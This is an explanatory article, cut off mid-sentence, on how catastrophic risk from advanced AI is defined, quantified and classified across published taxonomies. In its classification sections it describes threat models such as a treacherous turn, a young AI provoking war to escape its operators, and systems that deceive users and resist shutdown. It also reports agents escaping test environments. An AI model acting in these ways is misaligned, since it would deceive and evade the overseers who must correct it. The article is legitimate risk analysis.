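# Quantifying and classifying catastrophic risk from superintelligent AI, and the risk-management standards applied to it

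## What risk, catastrophe and deep uncertainty mean

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries developed its quantitative form in the mid-twentieth century. Governments, AI companies and researchers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence, particularly to the possibility that a very capable system will cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses it as a weapon or because its operators lose control of it. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate a rate from past cases. Lawmakers in the European Union and California still expect developers of the most advanced models to assess these risks, but have mostly left the method open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

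A superintelligence is an artificial system much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Nobody has built one yet. Many of the risk figures people cite are for less capable systems, and it's easy to mistake them for figures about superintelligence.

### Two definitions of risk

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years, Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), and recommended that each author choose his own definition and explain it. Two definitions have still become common.

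Kaplan had proposed one of them himself. To ask about the risk of an activity, Kaplan and Garrick argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and the damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of them:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

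Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence", as people often do. An accident with a one in ten chance of killing ten people this year and one with a one in a million chance of killing a million both come to one expected death. They are clearly different problems, and someone who studies catastrophes cares mostly about the difference. So Kaplan and Garrick kept probability and consequence separate. Their "risk curve" plots, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. To calculate it, we list the scenarios from least to most damaging and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, so the curve falls as damage increases.

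They also addressed an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. Critics had argued that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the ones to worry about are the ones the analysts didn't think of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a line to the list, number $N+1$, for "other". The analyst then has to estimate the probability of that line, and can always use the fact that no such scenario has happened so far, since it would otherwise have its own line. Kaplan and Garrick also argued that missing scenarios don't count against reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too.

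Both replies are weaker for AI. "It hasn't happened so far" counts as evidence when people have operated similar machines for years, but nobody has operated a superintelligence. The gap also need not be equally large for every option, since not building a system leaves the world closer to familiar conditions. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods assume engineers can specify most failures in advance, and that this assumption fails for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. The "other" line may therefore hold a large share of the probability.

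The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in its guidelines *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018). An effect here is any deviation from the expected, good or bad. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of an heir who doesn't yet know whether he will receive $1 million or $2 million. On their account he is uncertain but faces no risk, because he stands to lose nothing. Under ISO's definition he does face risk, because the amount may differ from what he expects.

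For catastrophes, the word "objectives" in ISO's definition matters more than the inclusion of good surprises. ISO wrote its guidelines for organizations, which measure risk against their own aims. Harm to outsiders therefore counts to the extent that the organization has made their safety an aim or has a duty towards them. ISO advises organizations to consider their obligations and the views of the people affected, but whoever writes the objectives still has a lot of discretion. Otherwise the two definitions are similar in practice. ISO notes that people usually express risk through its sources, the possible events, their consequences and their likelihood, which is nearly a triplet.

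### How much harm makes a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does serious harm on a worldwide scale. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Humanity never recovers from an existential catastrophe. A war that killed a billion people would therefore be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed relatively few people.

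Recent sources differ widely on how large "serious harm" has to be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about the harm AI might do by late 2030. It counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. It contrasts this with the threshold used in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which was 800 million deaths, or a tenth of the world's population. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, sets a far lower threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

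| Who set the level | Harm to people | Loss of money or property |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | about 800 million deaths | no figure |
| Saeri and colleagues (MIT) | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |
| California (SB 53) | death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | more than $1 billion |

California's threshold covers only harm from a single incident, so separate accidents that together kill 51 people don't qualify. The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee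 analysis. Legislators later halved the number, which shows that the threshold is a policy choice.

Even within one row, the financial and human thresholds don't match. Dividing the first by the second gives $100,000 per death at the MIT level and $20 million per death or serious injury at the Californian level. Nobody proposed these ratios, which result from the use of round numbers. As a result, though, a probability of "catastrophe" may mostly be a probability of financial loss. A hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in damage while killing a tiny fraction of a million people. The MIT level also covers harms without a price or a death toll, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the collapse of democratic norms as an example. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such anchors may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer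 in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Probabilities for different levels therefore cannot be compared. Measured in deaths, each level is one point on the damage axis of a risk curve, which only falls as the damage grows. The MIT panel gave most of the 24 risks on its list a probability of at least 10% by 2030. Forecasting tournaments produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date, and Saeri and colleagues themselves call the comparison difficult because the tournaments used a much stricter level. One person could consistently hold both views. The only logical constraint is that, for the same causes and period, 800 million deaths cannot be more probable than one million.

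None of these is a probability of catastrophe from superintelligence either. The list of 24 risks includes false information and environmental harm, and SB 53 covers any model that a developer trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, whether or not the model is superintelligent.

### Converting between periods

A probability also needs a period. Engineers generally state it per unit of time, for example per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains, while surveys about AI tend to use a date such as 2030 or 2100. If the probability of the event is $p$ in every year, and each year is independent of the others, then the chance of getting through $n$ years without it is $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one event in that time is

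$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Solving the formula for $p$ converts a probability over several years to an annual one: $p = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/n}$. A probability of 10% over five years becomes $1 - 0.9^{1/5}$, or about 2.1% a year. Dividing 10% by five gives 2%, which is close enough here, but this shortcut fails over long periods. At 2.1% a year, the formula gives about 79% over 75 years, while multiplication gives more than 150%, which is impossible. The period matters because 10% over a century is only about 0.1% a year, roughly a twentieth of the annual rate for 10% over five years.

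A constant rate is a poor assumption for AI because the systems change from year to year. Yearly probabilities of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% also combine to about 10% over five years, but the probability in the last year is eight times that in the first. The yearly figure of 2.1% puts two estimates on a common scale, but it isn't a forecast for any particular year.

### Frequency and degree of belief

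The constant rate also rests on an unstated assumption about what a probability is. Statisticians traditionally mean a frequency by "probability", which is how often something happens in repeated trials. Others mean a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is given what she knows. Kaplan and Garrick held that both groups were right but were talking about different things, and proposed keeping the word "probability" for belief.

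To give degrees of belief a common scale, they used a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, mixed well, from which one is drawn blindfolded. They defined "probability 0.632" as the confidence you have that the coupon drawn will be number 632 or lower. If you then say that your horse has a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, other people know what you mean, even though the race will happen only once. Kaplan later gave a mission to Mars as the standard case of such a one-off event. He thought it most useful to combine frequency with degree of belief. In this approach, a frequency exists or can be imagined, but nobody has measured it, so the analyst states a degree of belief about each value it might have.

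Estimates of catastrophe from AI are degrees of belief. Saeri and colleagues say that their own figures summarize what a panel believes, not how often anything happens. A degree of belief can imply a different long-term risk than a known frequency does. Suppose someone thinks it about 24% likely that the world faces a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, and about 76% likely that it faces no danger at all. Her risk over five years is $0.244 \times (1 - 0.9^5)$, or 10%, the same as under the constant rate. Over 75 years it is 24%, compared with 79% under the constant rate, because she thinks there is probably no danger. Two people who both say "10% by 2030" can therefore disagree by a factor of three about the rest of the century. After five years without a catastrophe, she should also lower her probability of the dangerous case from 24% to about 16%, whereas a known frequency would stay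 the same.

Kaplan, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, argued that degrees of belief are more than opinions, because two reasoners with the same information must assign the same probability. The evidence fixes that probability through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. This works well when there is a lot of evidence. With little evidence, the result depends heavily on each reasoner's starting probability, and there is very little evidence about superintelligence.

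### Kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself. You don't know which face of a fair die will come up, and studying the die for longer won't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If someone has painted the die and you haven't seen what is on the faces, looking at it would end that uncertainty. Kaplan placed aleatoric uncertainty with frequency and epistemic uncertainty with degree of belief in his table of meanings.

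In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities, by calculation or from records, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. Kaplan and Garrick used the same words differently, distinguishing risk from uncertainty by whether anyone stands to lose. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, extended Knight's idea to deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, its probabilities or how to value its outcomes. In the die example, the players would disagree about whether there is a die in the cup and what each of them would win or lose.

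Deep uncertainty should be treated separately, though Kaplan and Garrick would have disagreed. They regarded a lack of data as exactly the situation that calls for probability, and anyone can be pressed to name odds on anything. But if one model of the future puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 0.01%, their average is a legitimate degree of belief that hides the fact a decision-maker most needs, that the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of model.

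The uncertainty about superintelligence is mostly epistemic and deep. Chance plays some part, such as in whether an operator notices a fault in time, but the large unknowns are matters of fact. They include whether anyone can build such a system, what it would aim at, and whether people could still correct it. Research might answer some of these questions. Specialists also disagree about the model itself, meaning which chain of events leads to disaster. Jackson and colleagues describe catastrophic AI risk in general this way, with both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters in dispute. A system that nobody has observed can only be a harder case. People also disagree about how to value the outcomes. A better forecast would not settle whether extinction is a little worse than the death of nine tenths of humanity or incomparably worse.

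### The steps of an assessment

ISO divides the work into steps that an organization repeats as it learns more:

- Identify: find and describe what could happen, and from what sources.
- Analyse: work out the likelihood and the consequences, and how well existing safeguards perform.
- Evaluate: compare the result with criteria that the organization set at the start, and decide whether it has to act.
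- Treat: choose and carry out measures, then check whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO uses "risk assessment" to cover only identification, analysis and evaluation. Risk treatment is a separate step that follows, and its options include changing the likelihood, changing the consequences, and not starting the activity.

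## How catastrophic risks from AI are classified

Researchers sort the many scenarios for what could go wrong with AI into classes to make them manageable. Sorting can show which kinds of scenario nobody has examined yet, or who would have to act to prevent a disaster. Regulators also use classes to tell companies what to examine. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, names four systemic risks. In most existing schemes, the probabilities of the classes can't be added up to give the total risk from AI, because the schemes were designed for other purposes.

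A hypothetical case makes the schemes easier to compare. A company fears that a competitor will overtake it, so it releases a new model before finishing the safety tests. A small group that wants to kill as many people as possible uses the model to make a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic kills 50 million people.

### Sorting by the power of the AI

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is when they happen. They expect AI to gain power steadily, so the level also gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. There are three main levels:

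- Narrow AI may outperform every human in one field, but it has no general intelligence and can't improve itself. A terrorist might use it to design several dangerous viruses and start several pandemics at once.
- Young AI is somewhat more capable than most humans and has started to improve itself, but people could still stop it. It might provoke a nuclear war so that its operators release it in the hope that it will help them fight.
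- Mature AI has taken over the world. The usual example is the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses people as raw material.

They argue that different catastrophes dominate at each level. Narrow AI depends on people for its goals, so alignment (getting an AI's goals to match human values) does little to stop a terrorist whose AI already does what he wants.

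A young AI has little time to act, because its owners may switch it off and another project may soon produce a rival. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are trying to build such a system and that all of them will succeed within two years of one another. If the dates are evenly spaced, the teams finish about $730/100 \approx 7$ days apart. With only a week's lead, they expect an AI to use crude means, such as a simple bioweapon. They think even an AI with benevolent goals would behave in almost the same way at this stage, because it too would first have to survive. The argument holds for other numbers of teams as long as the lead is short. A mature AI is under much less pressure, and the fate of humanity then depends on the AI's final goals, or on whether it keeps working at all.

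The scheme's second dimension is whose action causes the catastrophe. The columns of Turchin and Denkenberger's table run from human error and human terror, through the AI's own bugs and misaligned goals, to the interaction of many agents. One column covers disasters that happen because nobody built an AI that could have prevented them. A risk's column shows where to aim prevention, for instance at scientists, states or the AI itself. Filling in the table led Turchin and Denkenberger to risks they thought other researchers had neglected, including bioterrorists with narrow AI and a mature AI that stops working after everything has come to depend on it. Many cells are empty, which may mean that the combination is impossible or only that nobody has thought of an example.

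The pandemic case fits two columns of Turchin and Denkenberger's table. The attackers belong under human terror, where the table already lists AI in dangerous biotechnology. The company belongs under humans who "rationally" take risks, a column for people who accept a small chance of disaster for their own profit. The AI's level is also unclear. General-purpose language models work across many fields, so "narrow" describes them badly, but a model that doesn't improve itself isn't a young AI either. Turchin and Denkenberger expected human-level AI that can't improve itself to pose risks similar to those of narrow AI, so the model probably fits best there. Strictly, though, the case falls outside their scheme, because they count only human extinction or the end of civilization as a catastrophe.

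### Sorting by cause and responsibility

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by how they became dangerous rather than by how powerful they are. It separates them by the cause of the danger and by whether it arose before or after deployment. The four causes are deliberate human action, human error, the system's environment, and changes the system makes to itself, which across the two stages give eight pathways.

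| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a cyberweapon | A hacker reverses the goal of a system for curing cancer, which then causes as much cancer as it can |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | Astronomers receive an alien signal that contains an unfriendly AI | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
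| Independently | A system acquires goals of its own while improving itself | A system pretends to be harmless for years and then takes over, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn" |

At the time, most safety researchers studied badly designed systems. Yampolskiy argued that deliberate malice was the bigger problem, because someone who wants to build a dangerous AI can give it every other kind of fault. He noted that some skeptics' objection, that the dangers are side effects of particular designs and might never appear in practice, does not apply to a system designed to be dangerous.

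He counted harmful orders from users as "on purpose, after deployment", so the attackers' actions in the pandemic case belong in that category. But the case also includes a mistake before deployment, because the company cut its tests short and so failed to find weaknesses the model already had.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, instead classified harms to whole societies by who is accountable. They asked whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they intend it. The answers lead to six types:

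1. Diffusion of responsibility: no single institution is mainly to blame. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the trading algorithms of many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes.
2. Bigger than expected: a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
3. Worse than expected: an email assistant gets better feedback when it makes its users nervous, and over the years a large part of the population becomes distrustful.
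4. Willful indifference: a company ignores its employees' warnings because the harmful product is profitable.
5. Criminal weaponization: someone loads a delivery drone with explosives.
6. State weaponization: a government uses armed drones for mass killing.

This scheme mainly highlights diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell imagine a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade mostly with one another. The companies produce cheap goods and make nearly everyone better off for a while. By the time people realize that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too much to shut them down. Nobody planned this outcome, and no single faulty machine or guilty company caused it.

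Critch and Russell criticized Yampolskiy's scheme because it assumes that a system's creators share a single intention, and so leaves such cases out. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Yampolskiy did mention groups of AIs that are each safe alone but dangerous together. But he classified them as systems that become dangerous independently, which hides the role of the companies that deployed them.

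The attackers in the pandemic case are criminals who weaponize AI. If the company's managers knew what the missing tests might have revealed, the case also counts as willful indifference. It arguably involves diffusion of responsibility too, because the pressure to release early came from competition that no single company controlled.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, chose four sources of risk that each call for intervention:

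- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause great harm. As an example of people with such motives they give Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and wanted to bring about the end of the world.
- AI race: competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, although this is in nobody's interest.
- Organizational risks: a developer with a poor safety culture has an accident, or lets someone steal its model.
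- Rogue AIs: people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

Two of these sources, the AI race and organizational failures, arise from neither the AI system itself nor its user's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI companies to be vulnerable to organizational failures like those behind the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. They suggest better biosecurity and restricted access to the most dangerous models against malicious use, international coordination against the race, audits and information security against organizational failures, and technical research against rogue AIs.

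The pandemic case belongs to three of these four classes. It is malicious use because of the attackers, a result of the AI race because competition led to the early release, and an organizational problem because the company released the model without finishing its tests. The fourth class, "rogue AIs", doesn't apply because the model did what its users asked.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Most of these scenarios involve a recognizable event, such as an attack or a takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, pointed out that research on existential risk has concentrated on such events, and sorted the risks by how the catastrophe comes about. In her "decisive" type, a superintelligence abruptly causes extinction or an irreversible decline. In her "accumulative" type, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a trigger causes a collapse from which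 it can't recover.

She illustrates the accumulative type with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, and criminals break into household devices. AI makes it easier to create pathogens, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust anything they read begin to riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have coped with any one of these problems.

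Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes by their source, reach and pace. A decisive catastrophe comes from one superintelligence that can reach every part of society, and it accelerates in one direction from the start. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many ordinary systems that each affect particular sectors, with the damage spreading through the links between them. It builds up slowly and may include partial recoveries. For the decisive type, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For the accumulative type, she recommends many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

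One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. The world recovered from COVID-19, and only a permanent collapse is existential. Her argument is stronger for accumulative catastrophes that are not existential, a version she also mentions.

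A pandemic that kills 50 million people isn't existential, so the hypothetical case again has to be made worse before Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks applies. Even then it is hard to classify, because it is sudden but not caused by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh allows that less general systems with extreme abilities could also cause a decisive catastrophe, yet her accumulative scenario includes AI-assisted bioterrorism. The classification seems to depend on the state of the world at the time. The catastrophe looks decisive if the pathogen is deadly enough to destroy a healthy society, but if the attack succeeds only because earlier disruptions have weakened hospitals and governments, it is the trigger of an accumulative catastrophe.

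Later authors have also moved the boundary between decisive and accumulative risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into "decisive" and "accumulative", and treats misuse and misalignment as separate classes. It puts the treacherous turn under misalignment, although Kasirzadeh would presumably call it decisive. A probability for "decisive risk" therefore means little unless the classification scheme is named.

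### A catalogue of published risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks that other authors had already listed. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, found that some documents sorted risks by cause and others by the harm done. They made two schemes because they found that no single one could cover both.

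For causes they started with Yampolskiy's pathways, tried to sort a sample of entries with them, changed the categories where entries didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. The resulting causal taxonomy records three things about each risk:

- Entity: a human, an AI or "other" causes it.
- Intent: the outcome is intentional, unintentional or "other".
- Timing: it happens before deployment, after deployment or "other".

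Every entry gets exactly one value on each line, which gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ possible combinations. "Other" covers cases where humans and AI cause the harm together, as well as descriptions too vague to classify.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm. It was developed in the same way from a 2022 scheme for language models. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

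Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the entries in their repository that they could classify by cause to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional causes account for 35% each, and 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before. These percentages measure how often documents describe each kind of risk, so a danger described in ten documents may be counted ten times. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is, or how risks interact. It also has limited bearing on superintelligence, since only four of the 74 documents are explicitly about artificial general intelligence.

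The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20, so anyone who treats a single published list as complete is probably leaving something out. Just 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, which is the danger behind the flash crash and the production web. The repository includes risks that only some authors noticed, but it can't include a risk that they all missed. It also excludes documents that aren't in English or that cover a single sector.

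If we treat the attack as the cause, the pandemic case fits one category of the causal taxonomy (human, intentional, post-deployment). In the domain taxonomy, it falls under at least three subdomains: the use of AI for weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics among developers, and AI with dangerous capabilities. The first and third overlap because the definition of dangerous capabilities includes malicious people as one way such capabilities lead to harm.

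### Why class probabilities don't add up

Suppose we know the probability of every scenario over some period and want the total. We count only the first catastrophe, so at most one scenario can occur and the probabilities can simply be added. The numbers below are invented, and the columns are the four classes of Hendrycks and colleagues.

| First catastrophe | Probability | Malicious use | AI race | Organizational | Rogue AI |
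|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic after a rushed release | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | – |
| Cyberattack with a carefully tested model | 1% | 1% | – | – | – |
| War between automated armies | 2% | – | 2% | – | – |
| Accident at a developer without competitors | 1% | – | – | 1% | – |
| Takeover by a rogue AI | 3% | – | – | – | 3% |
| Total | 10% | 4% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

The probability of a catastrophe is 10%. The four classes add up to 16%, because the pandemic counts three times. For two classes $A$ and $B$, the correct rule is

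$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

and with more classes there are more overlaps to correct for. Someone who only has the four class totals can't make the correction. All she can conclude is that the probability lies between 5%, if the largest class contains all the others, and 16%, if none of them overlap.

It doesn't help to assume that the classes are independent, meaning that a catastrophe of one kind makes the others neither more nor less likely. The total would then be

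$$1 - (0.96 \times 0.95 \times 0.96 \times 0.97) \approx 15.1\%$$

which is still half as high again as the true figure. Under independence, malicious use and the race would coincide with a probability of 4% × 5%, or 0.2%, but in the example they coincide with a probability of 3% because one scenario belongs to both.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes several catastrophic risks from AI as independent, including accumulative catastrophes and the misuse of an AI that is perfectly aligned with its owner. It argues that solving alignment would leave the other dangers in place. That can be true even if the dangers share causes, so the argument doesn't justify multiplying their probabilities as if they were statistically independent.

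Double counting also distorts decisions. If a biosecurity program reliably prevented the pandemic, the real risk would fall by about 3 percentage points, from 10% to 7%, but the sum of the classes would fall by 9 points, from 16% to 7%. The program would look three times as effective as it is. Someone comparing it with research on rogue AIs, where nothing is counted twice, would put too much money into biosecurity.

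One remedy is to assign every scenario to a single class. If the pandemic counts only as malicious use, the classes come to 4%, 2%, 1% and 3%. If it counts only as a result of the race, they come to 1%, 5%, 1% and 3%. Both sets add up to the correct total of 10%, but the ranking depends on the choice. Malicious use is the largest risk under the first rule and ties for the smallest under the second. A claim that one kind of AI risk is the biggest may therefore reflect only how someone classified the scenarios with several causes.

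A missing class causes the opposite error. Suppose a slow collapse that none of the four classes covers also has a 4% probability. The true total is then 14%, while the sum of the classes is still 16%. The two errors nearly cancel in this example, but a reader couldn't tell that from the sum alone.

Real estimates have the same problem. The MIT panel gave at least 13 of its 24 risks a probability of 10% or more, and those alone add up to at least 130%. The panel didn't make a mistake, because several of the risks can happen together, but its figures can't be added to get an overall probability.

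### Overlaps and gaps in each scheme

Adding the probabilities of each class of risk gives the total probability of catastrophe only if the classes don't overlap and none is missing. Few of the classification schemes meet either condition.

| Scheme | Can one catastrophe fall into several classes? | Can a catastrophe fall outside all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Yes | Yes |
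| Yampolskiy | Yes | Disputed |
| Critch and Russell | In practice | Not if the tree is sound |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh | In practice | Yes |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | No, by rule | No, thanks to "other" |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Yes | Yes |

The researchers mostly knew about the overlaps and had reasons to accept them. Yampolskiy wrote that most problems fit several of his categories, and that he listed each under the one where it was most likely to occur. Turchin and Denkenberger observed that real accidents usually combine errors at several levels, from lax regulation to careless operators. They still thought most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate there. This approach works for a self-driving car that fails to recognize a pedestrian, but less well for the pandemic, because the company may be much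 easier to influence than the attackers, who are the obvious main contributor.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to find places to intervene, and overlap between the classes does no harm for that purpose. Each class that contains the pandemic suggests another way to prevent it, so a government could act on biosecurity, competition and the company's internal audits at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected the classes to affect one another, since a severe attack could destabilize society and make other catastrophes more likely. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) makes a similar point about Yampolskiy's pathways and other such lists. An engineer who looks for a safeguard against each pathway in turn is less likely to miss a safeguard if the pathways overlap.

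Kasirzadeh goes further and considers it dangerous to strictly separate social harms from existential risks, because different specialists assess them with different methods and nobody watches how one kind turns into the other. She calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". Slattery and colleagues say their domains overlap because the risks themselves are interconnected. Disinformation made with AI, for instance, is both misinformation and misuse. They put each entry in the single most relevant domain, but only one person made each decision, and they haven't tested whether outsiders would decide the same way.

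Only two schemes try to avoid overlap by design, and applying either one requires judgment. Someone classifying the pandemic would record it as unintentional if they treated the company's decision, rather than the attack, as the cause. Critch and Russell were themselves unsure how to classify Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for hate speech. They placed it under "worse than expected" or "perhaps" under criminal weaponization.

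Making a classification complete is harder than keeping its categories separate, because nobody can inspect the scenarios that are missing. Turchin and Denkenberger wanted a full list, since an analyst who revises probabilities as evidence comes in needs to start with all the plausible hypotheses. But they thought it likely that their list lacked some of the most serious risks, and they deliberately left out others to avoid giving terrorists ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only to cover the main sources of risk. Kasirzadeh contrasts two types of risk without claiming that there are no others, and a sudden catastrophe that people cause with a fairly ordinary AI fits neither type well.

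Critch and Russell come closest to guaranteeing that their classification covers every risk. They adapted their method from the fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes. If the answers at each fork cover every possibility, so do the categories at the ends of the branches. In case the other categories leave a gap, they include one called diffusion of responsibility, for harms for which no single institution is mainly to blame.

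Critch and Russell also acknowledge that completeness alone doesn't make a classification useful. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every risk, but it wouldn't help anyone understand them. Their own scheme has a milder form of this problem. Its "worse than expected" class includes both an email assistant that makes people anxious and AI systems that deceive their users and resist being switched off. A single probability for that class would be hard to interpret, because it would combine a social nuisance with the loss of control over a superintelligence.

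To calculate a total risk, it's better to assign probabilities to scenarios than to classes, using a rule such as "the first catastrophe to happen" so that the scenarios don't overlap. Competition between developers makes several scenarios more likely, so an analyst can estimate each scenario with and without it rather than give it a separate probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* partly follows this approach by grouping race dynamics and accidents separately from misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. The list also needs Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for scenarios that nobody has thought of. A logical tree or a class called "other" can include such scenarios, but the analyst still has to estimate their probability.

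## Estimating from past events and from insurance methods

The most direct way to estimate a scenario's probability is to count how often similar things have happened. The analyst picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to base a rate on, and divides the number of bad outcomes by the number of cases. For example, NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, a rate of about 1.5% per flight.

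But every case belongs to many classes. After the second loss, in 2003, NASA made changes and flew 22 more missions without losing anyone. Someone who thinks those changes made the shuttle a different machine would use 0/22 instead, and she can't determine from the flight record whether she is right. The choice is much harder for AI, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no suitable class exists.

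### Reference classes for superhuman AI

In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected classes that people had used or might use for AI that surpasses humans. Five of them give a figure for extinction or serious failure, mostly over fifty years:

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.69% |
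| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0–58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | Chance that one kills everyone | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff got a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI causes human extinction by 2070, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. He also estimated that AI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's current resources. He called the exercise rough and meant the figures as starting points for people to adjust.

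The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. For the species class, his figure fell from 6.69% to 0.52% when he used a geometric mean, which gives small values more influence.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other with the reference class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replied that we can at least see which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This seems right, and it's probably the best use of his table. A person who fears AI because of what humans did to mammoths has to defend the claim that AI resembles a new species more than a new invention. But the table doesn't measure how strong that resemblance is, and her probability depends almost entirely on it.

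The collection also predates incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, as reported in Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). Nobody reported damage from those attacks, but a class of "AI systems to date" would now have to include these agents.

### When nothing has happened yet

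A class with no bad outcomes gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe after only 22 flights. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an alternative in the eighteenth century. Suppose that before seeing any data we consider every value of the unknown probability $p$, from 0 to 1, equally likely. After $n$ trials without an event, Bayes' theorem weights each value by $(1-p)^n$, its chance of producing such a clean record. The probability of an event in the next trial is the weighted average of $p$:

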